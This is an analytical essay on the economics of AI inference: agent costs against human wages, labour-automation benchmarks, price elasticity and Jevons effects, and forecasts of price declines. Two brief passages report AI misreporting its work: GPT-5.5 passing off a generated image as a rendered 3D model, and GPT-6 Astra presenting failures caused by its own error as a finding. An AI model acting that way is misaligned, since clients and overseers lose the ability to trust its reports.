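Review can be much cheaper in programming, where automated tests do part of it, so the price of inference matters more. Ord's estimates of agent costs are also early, dating from December 2025. At their most economical task lengths, the agents cost between $0.40 (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 (o3) for each hour of human work they replace, compared with Ord's figure of $120 an hour for a human engineer.

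Costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. On tasks that would take a human about an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 for each hour of human work, nearly three times the engineer's rate, and failed half the time. Ord suspected that the figures for OpenAI's models were several times too high because METR had used an older model's prices.

The later analysis of METR's data gives a far lower figure than Ord's. In that analysis, leading models complete tasks at the edge of their ability for about 3% of the human cost, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's wage, and this share has not risen as models have improved. If half the attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, the cost doubles to about $7 an hour, still a small fraction of an engineer's pay. The 3% figure is the better guide to what a buyer would pay because it is based on what agents spent on each task, rather than on the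 spending limits Ord used.

METR's newer measure, the expenditure horizon, suits open-ended work with no clear point of success. It is the budget at which spending on an AI and spending on people produce the same improvement. AI is the better value below that budget, and people are above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, though it considers this figure very uncertain.

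Agents with up to $10,000 to spend had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR did not test anything newer, such as Claude Fable 5, so the results are probably out of date. They also cover only agents working alone. A researcher who used the agents selectively might do better than an agent or a researcher alone, though METR's earlier work found that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it.

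### Whether the work is good enough

Freelance projects are a harder test. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests agents on 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months.

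The projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder, or $600 each on average. Suppose a client tries the AI on every project and pays a professional $600 whenever it fails. With Fable 5, the client avoids the $600 fee 15.8% of the time, so an attempt is worth $95. The table compares this value with the most that the testers let each agent spend:

| Model | Success rate | Value of an attempt | Spending limit |
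|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

An agent that spent its whole budget would therefore save the client nothing, even before the cost of review. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, and a client could choose projects that suit the AI. Inference is a large cost here, so falling prices could change the comparison substantially. At a 5-fold annual decline, Fable 5's $150 limit would fall to $30 in a year, leaving $65 of each attempt's value to pay for review.

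Clients can't yet leave that review to another AI. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so people rejected at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A reviewer has to open the model in the right software to discover this.

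Success rates fell with length on METR's software tasks, but not on these projects. Since a longer project usually costs more to commission, AI may be more competitive on long projects than on short ones.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a November test, none of six models met the standard for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's overall capability index.

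Some of the errors would take a careful reviewer to find. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

AI work that always needs revision can still be worth buying. In the analyst example, if the reviewer rejected every report (p = 0) and each took two hours to correct, the AI would still save two of the five hours. Epoch AI's tests leave out some tasks that AI already does well. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

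### How computing costs could cap wages

If an AI can do a whole job with no human review or correction, the hours saved equal the hours the job takes, and the break-even wage becomes:

**maximum wage = cost of the computing that does the same work / hours the work takes a person**

No employer has a financial reason to pay a worker more than the cost of the computing that could do the same job. If $40 of computing could replace an eight-hour day, the maximum wage for that job would be $5 an hour. If the price of that capability then fell 13-fold in a year, the maximum would fall to 38 cents an hour. Retraining would help only if AI couldn't do the new job.

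The argument depends on three debatable assumptions: that AI can do the entire job, that employers can rent all the computing they want at about the current price, and that customers don't care whether a person did the work.

Many jobs combine tasks that AI can do with others that it can't. Suppose a project takes ten hours at $50 an hour, or $500, and AI does eight hours of that work for $20. At the same wage, the project now costs $120. If customers respond by ordering more than five times as many projects, employers need more hours of human work than before, and wages can rise. If orders grow less than fivefold, employers need fewer hours. Either way, the computing cost doesn't cap the wage for the two remaining hours until AI can do that work as well. In the GDPval calculation, review is one of the tasks that humans still do.

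Computing may also be too scarce to replace everyone. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour and does the work of three people, employers would pay a person at most $1 an hour for the same work. But if drug developers will pay $90 an hour for that accelerator, the maximum wage rises to $30, and people keep any job where their work is worth less than $30 an hour. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is growing quickly too. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) measured that growth for work done by agents. More efficient models would lower the maximum wage even if rents stayed the same, because each accelerator could replace more people.

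Finally, some customers want a person to do the work, and may pay for a live musician or a human carer even when a machine could do as well. The law may also require a human judge. Wages in this work depend on how much customers spend on it and how many displaced workers compete for it.

Even where the cap applies, it limits wages in dollars but not what they can buy, because cheap AI would also lower the price of whatever AI produces. It probably wouldn't lower the price of land.

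### Model prices and the number of agents

The cost of running a model also determines how many AI workers a given stock of chips can support. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates this number for the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production, to calculate how many GB300s manufacturers could build, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

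The number of agents depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, puts it at 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 32 to 63 times as many. Because agents can run nonstop, each can work as many hours a week as about four full-time employees. The DeepSeek agents would therefore match the hours of about 8 billion workers, while the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers today. This comparison covers only hours, not the quality or quantity of the work, and it is unclear whether there would be enough work for so many agents.

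Li and Bye's revenue estimate implies an hourly price for an agent. They calculate that if only 20% of the computing served paying customers at current API prices, revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. This range appears to correspond to the 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents, which would mean each costs about $50 an hour. If prices were proportional to the hardware used, a DeepSeek agent would cost between $0.80 and $1.60 an hour.

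The experts in GDPval earned about $54 an hour at median wages. To break even, an agent that costs $50 an hour has to save about 56 minutes of human work for every hour it runs, after review and corrections. The DeepSeek agent would have to save only one or two minutes, but a less capable model may save no time on difficult work.

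## Falling prices, total use and total spending

When AI gets cheaper, customers use more of it. Whether they also spend more depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in the quantity they buy when the price falls 1%. For large changes, the usual formula uses logarithms:

**elasticity = ln(new quantity / old quantity) / ln(old price / new price)**

Spending is price times quantity. If the price falls F-fold and the elasticity is E, quantity rises by a factor of F^E and spending changes by a factor of F^(E − 1). Spending therefore rises only if the elasticity is above one.

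| Elasticity | Use if the price halves | Spending if the price halves | Spending if the price falls 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | −29% | −72% |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | +15% | +67% |
| 2 | 4 times | doubles | 13 times |

### What Jevons claimed about coal

People who expect spending on AI to rise often cite the Jevons paradox. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase Britain's total coal use. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Their iron output must have grown about 30-fold or more.

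Jevons was writing about a physical resource, coal. In AI, computing and electricity correspond to the coal, and tokens are closer to the iron. Rapid growth in tokens is therefore not enough to show a Jevons effect in the original sense or a rise in spending. Suppose tokens rise 10-fold while the price per token falls 10-fold. Spending doesn't change. If the computing per token falls 4-fold and the electricity per unit of computing falls by a third, total computing rises 2.5-fold and electricity use rises by two-thirds.

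### The November 2026 figures

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that paid token use rose 79% from October to November, while the average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%. The figures are consistent apart from rounding, since 1.79 × 0.61 is 1.09. They imply an elasticity of about 1.2, the ratio of the log changes in use and price (0.58 / 0.49).

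EconoTimes names no source for these numbers and published them on 26 November, before the month was over. They probably come from a monthly report on OpenRouter by the bank JPMorgan. 赵's *AI需求分化* describes the September edition of that report, which has the same measures of token use and price, rents for the same three accelerators and spot prices for the same two memory chips. If the numbers do come from JPMorgan's report, they describe one marketplace, and perhaps only part of it, because JPMorgan's September total works out at about 137 trillion tokens, while OpenRouter's own count implies about 577 trillion.

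OpenRouter's data on paid use, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), are a better basis because their scope is clear. They exclude subscriptions, direct purchases from AI companies, free models, resellers and customers who use their own API keys. The table applies the elasticity formula to both sets of data:

| Period in 2026 | Tokens | Average price | Spending | Implied elasticity |
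|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September (JPMorgan) | 30-fold | −55% | 14-fold | 4.3 |
| Early January to mid-November (OpenRouter) | 44-fold | −83% | 7.6-fold | 2.1 |
| August to September (JPMorgan) | +71% | −25% | +28% | 1.9 |
| October to November (EconoTimes) | +79% | −39% | +8% | 1.2 |
| Latest four weeks to mid-November (OpenRouter) | +39% | −28% | 0% | 1.0 |

OpenRouter's own elasticity measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. Customers' sensitivity to price is unlikely to have changed that much in half a year. The measure more likely varies because it counts all growth in use as a response to price, including growth that would have happened anyway. If the true elasticity was 1.2 throughout, the 55% fall in price in the year to September would explain only a 2.6-fold increase in tokens, and better models and new uses would have to account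 for a further 11- or 12-fold increase.

The average price can also fall without any model getting cheaper. Suppose customers spend $100 on 100 million tokens in October. In November they buy the same tokens at the same prices, and a new application sends another 79 million tokens to a model priced at $0.11 per million. Use rises 79%, spending rises 9% and the average price falls 39%. These changes nearly match the reported figures, even though nobody has responded to a lower price.

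Something like this probably happened. overfeed.news found that 83% of the paid models on OpenRouter kept the same list price throughout November, and that the rest had 129 cuts and 123 increases. Those counts give every model equal weight, so a cut to one very popular model could still matter. But use moved to new, cheap models. In *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%*, 宋 (2026) reports that two of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and Tencent's Hy4 Flash, processed half of all OpenRouter's tokens in the last full week of November. Tencent had released Hy4 Flash only on 16 November.

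### Estimates of the response to price

The main econometric estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which used records of API use from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. The paper estimated short-run price elasticities just above one and concluded that the scope for Jevons effects was limited. With an elasticity of 1.1, for example, halving the price would raise spending by only 7%.

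They call the estimates preliminary, and a short-run elasticity leaves out uses that take time to develop. A company may need a year to rebuild a process around cheap agents, so the long-run response could be larger. But when one model gets cheaper, some of its new customers come from rival models, so an elasticity estimated for single models would overstate the response of the whole market. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, had already found that some new models on OpenRouter mostly attracted new users while others mostly took demand from competitors, and that many applications used several models at once.

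A 2026 successor by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also called *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, reports that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. According to a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms used some of the savings to buy better models. The token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Such upgrades raise the average price per token, so that average can understate how much cheaper a fixed capability has become. In late 2026 the shift to cheap open-weight models had the opposite effect.

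A temporary discount was closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenRouter's customers could use two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra, at half price. OpenAI's cuts on 30 July took the total reduction to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 1.11-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no discount. If use of Luna and Terra would have grown as much as Sol's without the price cuts, the implied elasticities are about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra.

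Sol is an imperfect comparison because some of its customers may have switched to the discounted models. All three models had also been on sale for less than three weeks, so their use might have grown at different rates even without the discount. The prices of Luna and Terra doubled when the discount ended, but their combined daily use averaged 38% more over the next six days than during the discount, so price wasn't the only thing affecting demand.

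OpenRouter also reports that about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. This doesn't show that customers switched, because shares have to add up to 100%. Luna and Terra's share of all tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Even if every extra token had been new use, competitors' combined share would have fallen by 6.6 percentage points. It fell by 5.3 points, and competitors' use rose slightly in absolute terms. The discount may therefore have expanded the market more than OpenRouter's summary suggests.

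### How fast token volumes have grown

OpenRouter's total volume, including free use, grew about 35-fold between January and late November 2026. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports the October total and the growth rates that imply the January and September figures. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports the volume for the week to 22 November, and 宋 reports it for the following week.

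| Period in 2026 | Tokens (trillions) | Weekly average (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| January | about 32 | 7 |
| September | about 577 | 135 |
| October | 790 | 178 |
| Week to 15 November | 194 | 194 |
| Week to 22 November | 210 | 210 |
| Week to 29 November | 252 | 252 |

Google's growth has been slower but starts from a much larger base. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago, which is growth of about 18-fold a year. Google also runs models inside its own products, such as its search engine, so it doesn't charge customers for many of these tokens.

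Growth in token counts overstates growth in useful work when agents' share of tokens rises, because agents use most of their tokens to reread text. Accounts that OpenRouter classifies as agentic produced 76% of its token volume in October, up from 8% a year earlier.

### Whether business spending is slowing

Reported growth in spending before the summer of 2026 may support a strong Jevons effect, but the index behind it may not measure total spending. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who argued that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more work. The article reports that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to Silicon Data's Token Expenditure Index. But Phillips describes that index as an average price per million tokens, weighted by volume. If that is right, the doubling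 means that customers were paying twice as much per token, probably because they had moved to more expensive models.

In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) gives better evidence for growth. Among the businesses that Ramp tracks, token use rose 11.1-fold and spending rose 4.7-fold, and Anthropic's securities filing shows a 13.6-fold rise in sales. These figures show that spending can grow very quickly while prices fall, but not that falling prices caused the growth, since the models also became far more useful.

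Ramp's more recent data are very different. Fortune (2026) reported in September that frontier models' share of use among Ramp's customers fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. The top 1% of spenders, who account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. According to Phillips, total token spending by Ramp's customers was flat in August and September even as they used more tokens. This implies an elasticity of about one.

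In late November, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. Heavy users have the most to gain from sending routine work to cheap models, and Kharazian says a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of it. If other companies follow them, spending could stay flat for longer. Dubach reaches a similar conclusion because volumes and prices have been changing at about the same rate, and argues that cheaper inference alone won't pay for the industry's investment in data centres.

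This is the strongest evidence against a large Jevons effect in dollars, but it covers only a few months right after unusually large price cuts. A price cut lowers the bill for existing work immediately, while new uses take longer to appear. Some of the August decline could also be a statistical artefact. If Ramp picked the top 1% by their spending in an earlier month, the group would include companies whose spending was temporarily high that month and would tend to fall afterwards even without price cuts.

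Ramp's customers are also only part of the market. OpenAI's total revenue was almost 50% higher in the third quarter than in the second. This is consistent with Ramp's figures, because a slowdown takes time to show up in quarterly totals. If spending had grown 20% a month until July and then stopped growing, the third-quarter total would still have been 42% higher than the second-quarter total. Fourth-quarter revenue will be a better test of whether the slowdown extends beyond Ramp's customers.

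### Computing capacity and electricity

Growth in computing is closer to what Jevons described. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity is the amount of work the available chips could do, so it is an upper limit on use. More supply would normally push prices down, but accelerator rents rose in November, which suggests that demand for computing was growing faster than supply.

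Tokens on OpenRouter grew far more than 4.6-fold. The marketplace may have gained customers from elsewhere, but its customers also moved to models that need less computing per token. Hy4 Flash, for example, uses 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters at a time. Tencent charges 0.02 yuan per million tokens for the model's cached input, a twenty-fifth of the price of new input, partly because cached input takes less computing.

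Electricity use has grown much more slowly than any of these. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and that their consumption had grown about 12% a year since 2017. It projected that consumption by servers with AI accelerators would grow about 30% a year. The data-centre total includes AI training and ordinary computing, such as websites and data storage, so it is a poor measure of inference.

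Electricity data also can't show how customers respond to token prices. Electricity use depends on how many chips companies install and how efficient those chips are, and companies may order chips years before the demand for them arrives. To find a Jevons effect on electricity, researchers would have to estimate how much electricity AI would have used if chips and models had not become more efficient. It might have used more, because each token would have taken more energy, or less, because most of today's agents would have been too expensive to run.

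## Price declines in other technologies and forecasts for inference

Many technologies have become steadily cheaper over decades, and researchers have tested how well simple rules predict those declines. The results give some idea of how long AI prices could keep falling and how wrong a forecast of them could be.

### Two rules for falling costs

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane depends on how many the industry has already built. The general form of this rule is the experience curve:

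**C = C₁ × x^(−b)**

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far and C is the cost of the latest one. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), a fall of 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling lowers the cost by about 20%. If the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th would cost about $80 and the 4,000th about $64.

The alternative rule, a generalised form of Moore's law, depends only on time:

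**C = C₀ × e^(−rt)**

Here C₀ is the cost at the start, t is time in years and r is the log rate of decline. If costs fall with production, a buyer or government can speed up the decline by ordering more, but extra orders make no difference if costs fall only with time.

Price data rarely show which rule is right, because production usually grows exponentially too. If x grows at a log rate of g a year, both rules give the same costs, with b = r / g. For AI, Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If total output has grown 4.6-fold a year and prices have fallen 13-fold a year, b is ln(13) / ln(4.6), or about 1.7, and each doubling of output lowers the price by 69%. If output has instead grown 2.6-fold a year, each doubling lowers the price by 84%. An experience curve for AI therefore depends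 heavily on what counts as a unit of output.

The experience curve and the time-based rule give different forecasts only when output growth changes. If output growth slowed from 4.6-fold to 2-fold a year, the experience curve would predict that prices fall 3.2-fold a year, while the time-based rule would still predict 13-fold.

### How accurate such forecasts have been

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. For each past year, they fitted the rules to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with later costs. The experience curve, which predicts cost from cumulative production, did best, and the rule that predicts cost from time was close behind. Under their error model, a typical forecast is wrong by a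 factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

They also tested a rule based on annual production, which would fit if costs fell only through economies of scale. That rule was less accurate at short horizons, so past production seems to matter as well as current volume. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later confirmed that the experience curve is only slightly better than the time-based rule. When one method's forecast is far off, the other's usually is too, in the same direction.

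Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated cost as a random walk. Each year its logarithm falls by r on average, plus or minus a random shock that permanently changes the level. If the shocks are independent, the forecast error has a standard deviation, in logs, of about:

**K × √(h + h²/n)**

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead, and n is the number of years of past data. The h term comes from future shocks adding up, and the h²/n term comes from error in the estimated trend. In tests on 53 technologies, the squared forecast errors grew with the horizon roughly in line with this formula but were about twice as large, because good years tended to follow good years.

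Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship, and extending them to a decline of 13-fold a year gives an annual volatility (K) of 1.0 or 2.0 in log terms. Even with the lower value, a three-year forecast based on three years of data has a standard deviation of 2.4 in logs, or a factor of almost 12, if shocks are independent. The central forecast would be a 2,200-fold fall in price, with a one-standard-deviation range from about 190-fold to 25,000-fold. These figures extrapolate far beyond Farmer and Lafond's data, in which the fastest technology improved only a third as fast in log terms.

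The tests may also make technological progress look more reliable than it is, because they exclude technologies whose costs didn't reliably fall, which a forecaster can't identify in advance. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose about 14% a year.

### Four precedents

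The cost of computing fell by a factor of hundreds of billions over about 60 years from 1940, according to TechSpot's account of Epoch AI's data. That is a decline of roughly 35% a year. Engineers sustained it by replacing the underlying technology several times, moving from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), whom Farmer and Lafond cite, found that progress sped up over the long run. Costs can therefore keep falling after one technology reaches its limits, if a new one is ready in time.

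**Storage.** In the data Farmer and Lafond had in 2015, the cost of hard-disk storage fell about 44% a year over 20 years, and the cost of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, fell about 36% a year over 37 years. But DRAM's yearly cost changes varied so much that, by their model, its cost would rise in about one year in eight. Even after decades of decline, a component's price can rise sharply when demand outgrows supply, as in the memory shortage of 2026.

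**DNA sequencing.** The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome since 2001. Our World in Data's *Costs of 66 different technologies over time* (2025) lists this series among the sources for Farmer and Lafond's data. The cost fell in three distinct phases:

| Period | Cost at start and end | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 1.5-fold a year |
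| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5.5-fold a year |
| October 2011 to October 2013 | $7,700 to $5,100 | 1.2-fold a year |

Laboratories switched to a new generation of sequencing machines around the start of 2008, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell 21-fold in the year to October 2008. Extending the 2007–2011 trend by two years would have given a forecast of about $250 for 2013, one-twentieth of the actual cost. A few years of very fast decline can come from a single change of method, so they are a poor basis for a forecast.

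**Solar panels.** Farmer and Lafond report that solar capacity cost $256 a watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 to 2013 the cost fell about 10% a year, despite a rise in the 2000s that Nagy and colleagues attribute partly to material costs. Extending that rate gives about $0.30 for 2023, in 2013 dollars. The blog post *AI learning rate* puts the actual 2023 price at $0.30, which is about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was slightly too high, but well within one standard deviation, which is a factor of two under Farmer and Lafond's method.

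Solar panel prices fell faster than the other costs of an installation. Those other costs now make up more of the bill, so the price of solar electricity falls more slowly than the price of a panel. Similarly, the cost of human review makes the cost of a finished AI task fall more slowly than the price of inference.

### Epoch AI's comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye conclude that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These figures seem to be ratios of log rates, so "18 times faster" means that AI prices fall as far in one year as battery prices did in 18. Battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, a log rate of ln 100 / 33 = 0.14 a year. AI prices fall 13-fold a year, a log rate of ln 13 = 2.56, which is about 18 times as high.

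The middle column below is calculated from Roodman and Bye's ratios. The last column repeats the comparison for AI capabilities that are already two years old, whose prices fall only 4.7-fold a year:

| Technology | Roodman and Bye's ratio | Implied fall per year | Ratio for two-year-old AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47% | 2.4 |
| Computing | 6 | 35% | 3.6 |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13% | 11 |
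| Electricity | 54 | 5% | 33 |

The last column is arguably the fairer comparison. The DNA series follows one product, a sequenced genome, from 2001, while the AI average includes many scores that models had only just reached. Even so, AI prices fell the fastest of the five.

The comparison also favours AI because its detailed data begin in 2023, while the other rates are averages over decades that include slow periods. In the four years from October 2007, the cost of sequencing fell at a log rate of 1.7, and AI's average rate is only 1.5 times that. The summary of Roodman's full report describes AI's price as falling faster than these technologies "ever fell". That is true of the long-run averages but not of every year, since the cost of sequencing fell 21-fold in one year. TechSpot notes that the computing data end in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973.

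Benchmark scores are a less reliable unit than physical goods. A kilowatt-hour was the same in 1930 and 1970, but a new model can match an older one's score without being as useful in other work. Farmer and Lafond faced a milder version of this problem with televisions, which improved so much that the price of a set understates the progress. AI prices can understate or overstate progress, because new models may have been trained on the test questions. The choice of AI index matters even more. The first version of Zhu's index fell 52% a year, slightly faster than the cost of DNA sequencing, while the revised version fell 40% a year, between the rates for computing and DNA sequencing.

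Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are subsidising AI, and expected that prices would fall much more slowly if they covered the companies' losses. The subsidy probably has a modest effect on the rate of decline. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 was 109% of its revenue, so its costs were about 2.1 times its revenue. If prices had covered all costs in 2023 and now covered less than half, including the losses in prices would lower the average decline from 13-fold to about 10-fold a year.

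### How far each cause can go

Some of the causes of the price decline can work only once. Others can continue, but more slowly than prices have been falling.

A provider can't sell below cost for long, so cutting margins can lower prices only so far. *Observations about LLM inference pricing* cites DeepSeek's theoretical profit of 545% over cost. Removing that entire profit would lower the price about 6.5-fold. If prices fell 13-fold a year, they would fall that much in less than nine months.

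Reducing the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 4 cut the cost about threefold in Erdil's model. Going from 4 bits to 1 would shrink the weights by at most another factor of four, and the AI model would probably lose some capability.

Better serving software can bring an accelerator closer to its rated speed but not past it. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, the arithmetic units were busy half the time with 200 short requests, so better software could at most double the speed. Long contexts leave more room for improvement because fewer requests fit in memory.

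A model that writes 3,600 reasoning tokens before a 1,000-token answer could become 4.6 times cheaper per task by giving the same answer without reasoning. Any further saving in tokens would have to come from shortening the answer.

**Chips.** Hardware can keep improving for years, but slowly. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, computing would become 54 times cheaper in ten years. A price that falls 13-fold a year drops by the same factor in 19 months. More memory and faster links can add to the hardware gains, as the difference between the 4.6-fold and 2.6-fold growth in capacity suggests.

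The largest uncertainty is how small a model can be and still have a given capability. If capability density kept growing at the rate Xiao and colleagues measured, a model equal to today's 70-billion-parameter models would need 6.5 billion parameters after one year, 600 million after two and about 5 million after four. A 5-million-parameter model takes up about 5 MB at 8 bits per parameter, which is very little space for broad factual knowledge. It could look facts up instead, but then it would have to read more tokens for each question.

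Benchmarks don't help find this minimum size. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so a list of all the correct answers fits in 50 bytes. A tiny model trained on those answers could score 100% without storing any scientific knowledge.

### What electricity and chips cost at the limit

Electricity sets a lower bound on the cost of running a model of a given size. A model with 1 billion active parameters needs about 2 billion operations per token, or 2 × 10^15 per million tokens. At 10^12 operations per joule, that takes 2,000 joules, or 0.00056 kWh. At $0.08 per kWh, the electricity for a million tokens costs about $0.00004.

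The assumed efficiency is realistic. An H200 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, so its rated efficiency is nearly three times the assumed figure. The difference allows for the power used by cooling and the rest of the server.

The accelerator itself costs far more than its electricity. At full speed, an H200 needs one second to process those million tokens, and at $3 an hour that second costs $0.0008. Both costs rise in proportion to the number of active parameters:

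| Active parameters | Electricity per million tokens | Accelerator per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $0.00004 | $0.0008 |
| 12 billion | $0.0005 | $0.01 |
| 37 billion | $0.0016 | $0.03 |
| 70 billion | $0.003 | $0.06 |

These figures assume that the arithmetic units are never idle for lack of data or customers, so real costs are higher. Tencent's Hy4 Flash, with 12 billion active parameters, costs about 7 cents per million tokens of new input. That is around seven times the accelerator bound and 130 times the electricity bound.

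Electricity is not the first limit on the price of small models. Without improvements in energy efficiency, accelerators would have to become almost 20 times cheaper before electricity cost as much as the hardware. Electricity can still limit how many accelerators companies run, because a data centre can't operate without a grid connection.

If prices fell 13-fold a year, a token price of $0.10 would reach the accelerator bound for a 1-billion-parameter model in less than two years. After that, prices could keep falling at that rate only if computing became much cheaper or models became even smaller. The price per task could also keep falling if models used fewer tokens.

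### How earlier forecasts fared

The best-known rule of thumb comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in February 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI falls about 10-fold every 12 months. As evidence, he cited a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024 (quoted in Willison, 2025). But GPT-4o launched at about a fifth of GPT-4's price, and the 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and less capable model.

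The rule of a 10-fold fall per year has forecast prices fairly well for buyers who can choose the cheapest adequate model. Roodman and Bye's average decline is slightly faster than that, and CatalystNeuro estimated a 30-fold fall over the year to August 2026. The rule greatly overestimated the decline for the typical model on sale. Quality-adjusted prices fell only 2.1-fold a year in the first version of Zhu's index and 1.7-fold in the revised one.

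Epoch AI's early warning that the steepest price declines might not last also looks justified. The later average decline of 13-fold a year is near the bottom of the 9- to 900-fold range in its *LLM inference price trends*.

Expert forecasts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three. AI companies have an interest in forecasting cheaper AI because such forecasts encourage customers to build products that depend on AI. Roodman and Bye don't forecast how long the decline will last.

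### Three projections

The table shows what would happen to the price of a task that costs $1 today if the required capability stayed the same:

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: 13-fold every year | 7.7 cents | 0.05 cents | 0.0003 cents |
| Slowing: 13-fold in the first year, then the log rate halves each year | 7.7 cents | 1.1 cents | 0.7 cents |
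| Stalled: only chips improve, by 30% a year | 77 cents | 46 cents | 27 cents |

The fast case requires prices to fall 2,200-fold in three years. If chips improved 49% a year, providers gave up a profit as large as DeepSeek's theoretical one, and precision fell from 4 bits to 1, the price would fall about 85-fold. The remaining 26-fold reduction would have to come from smaller models, better software and fewer tokens, which is plausible given recent progress.

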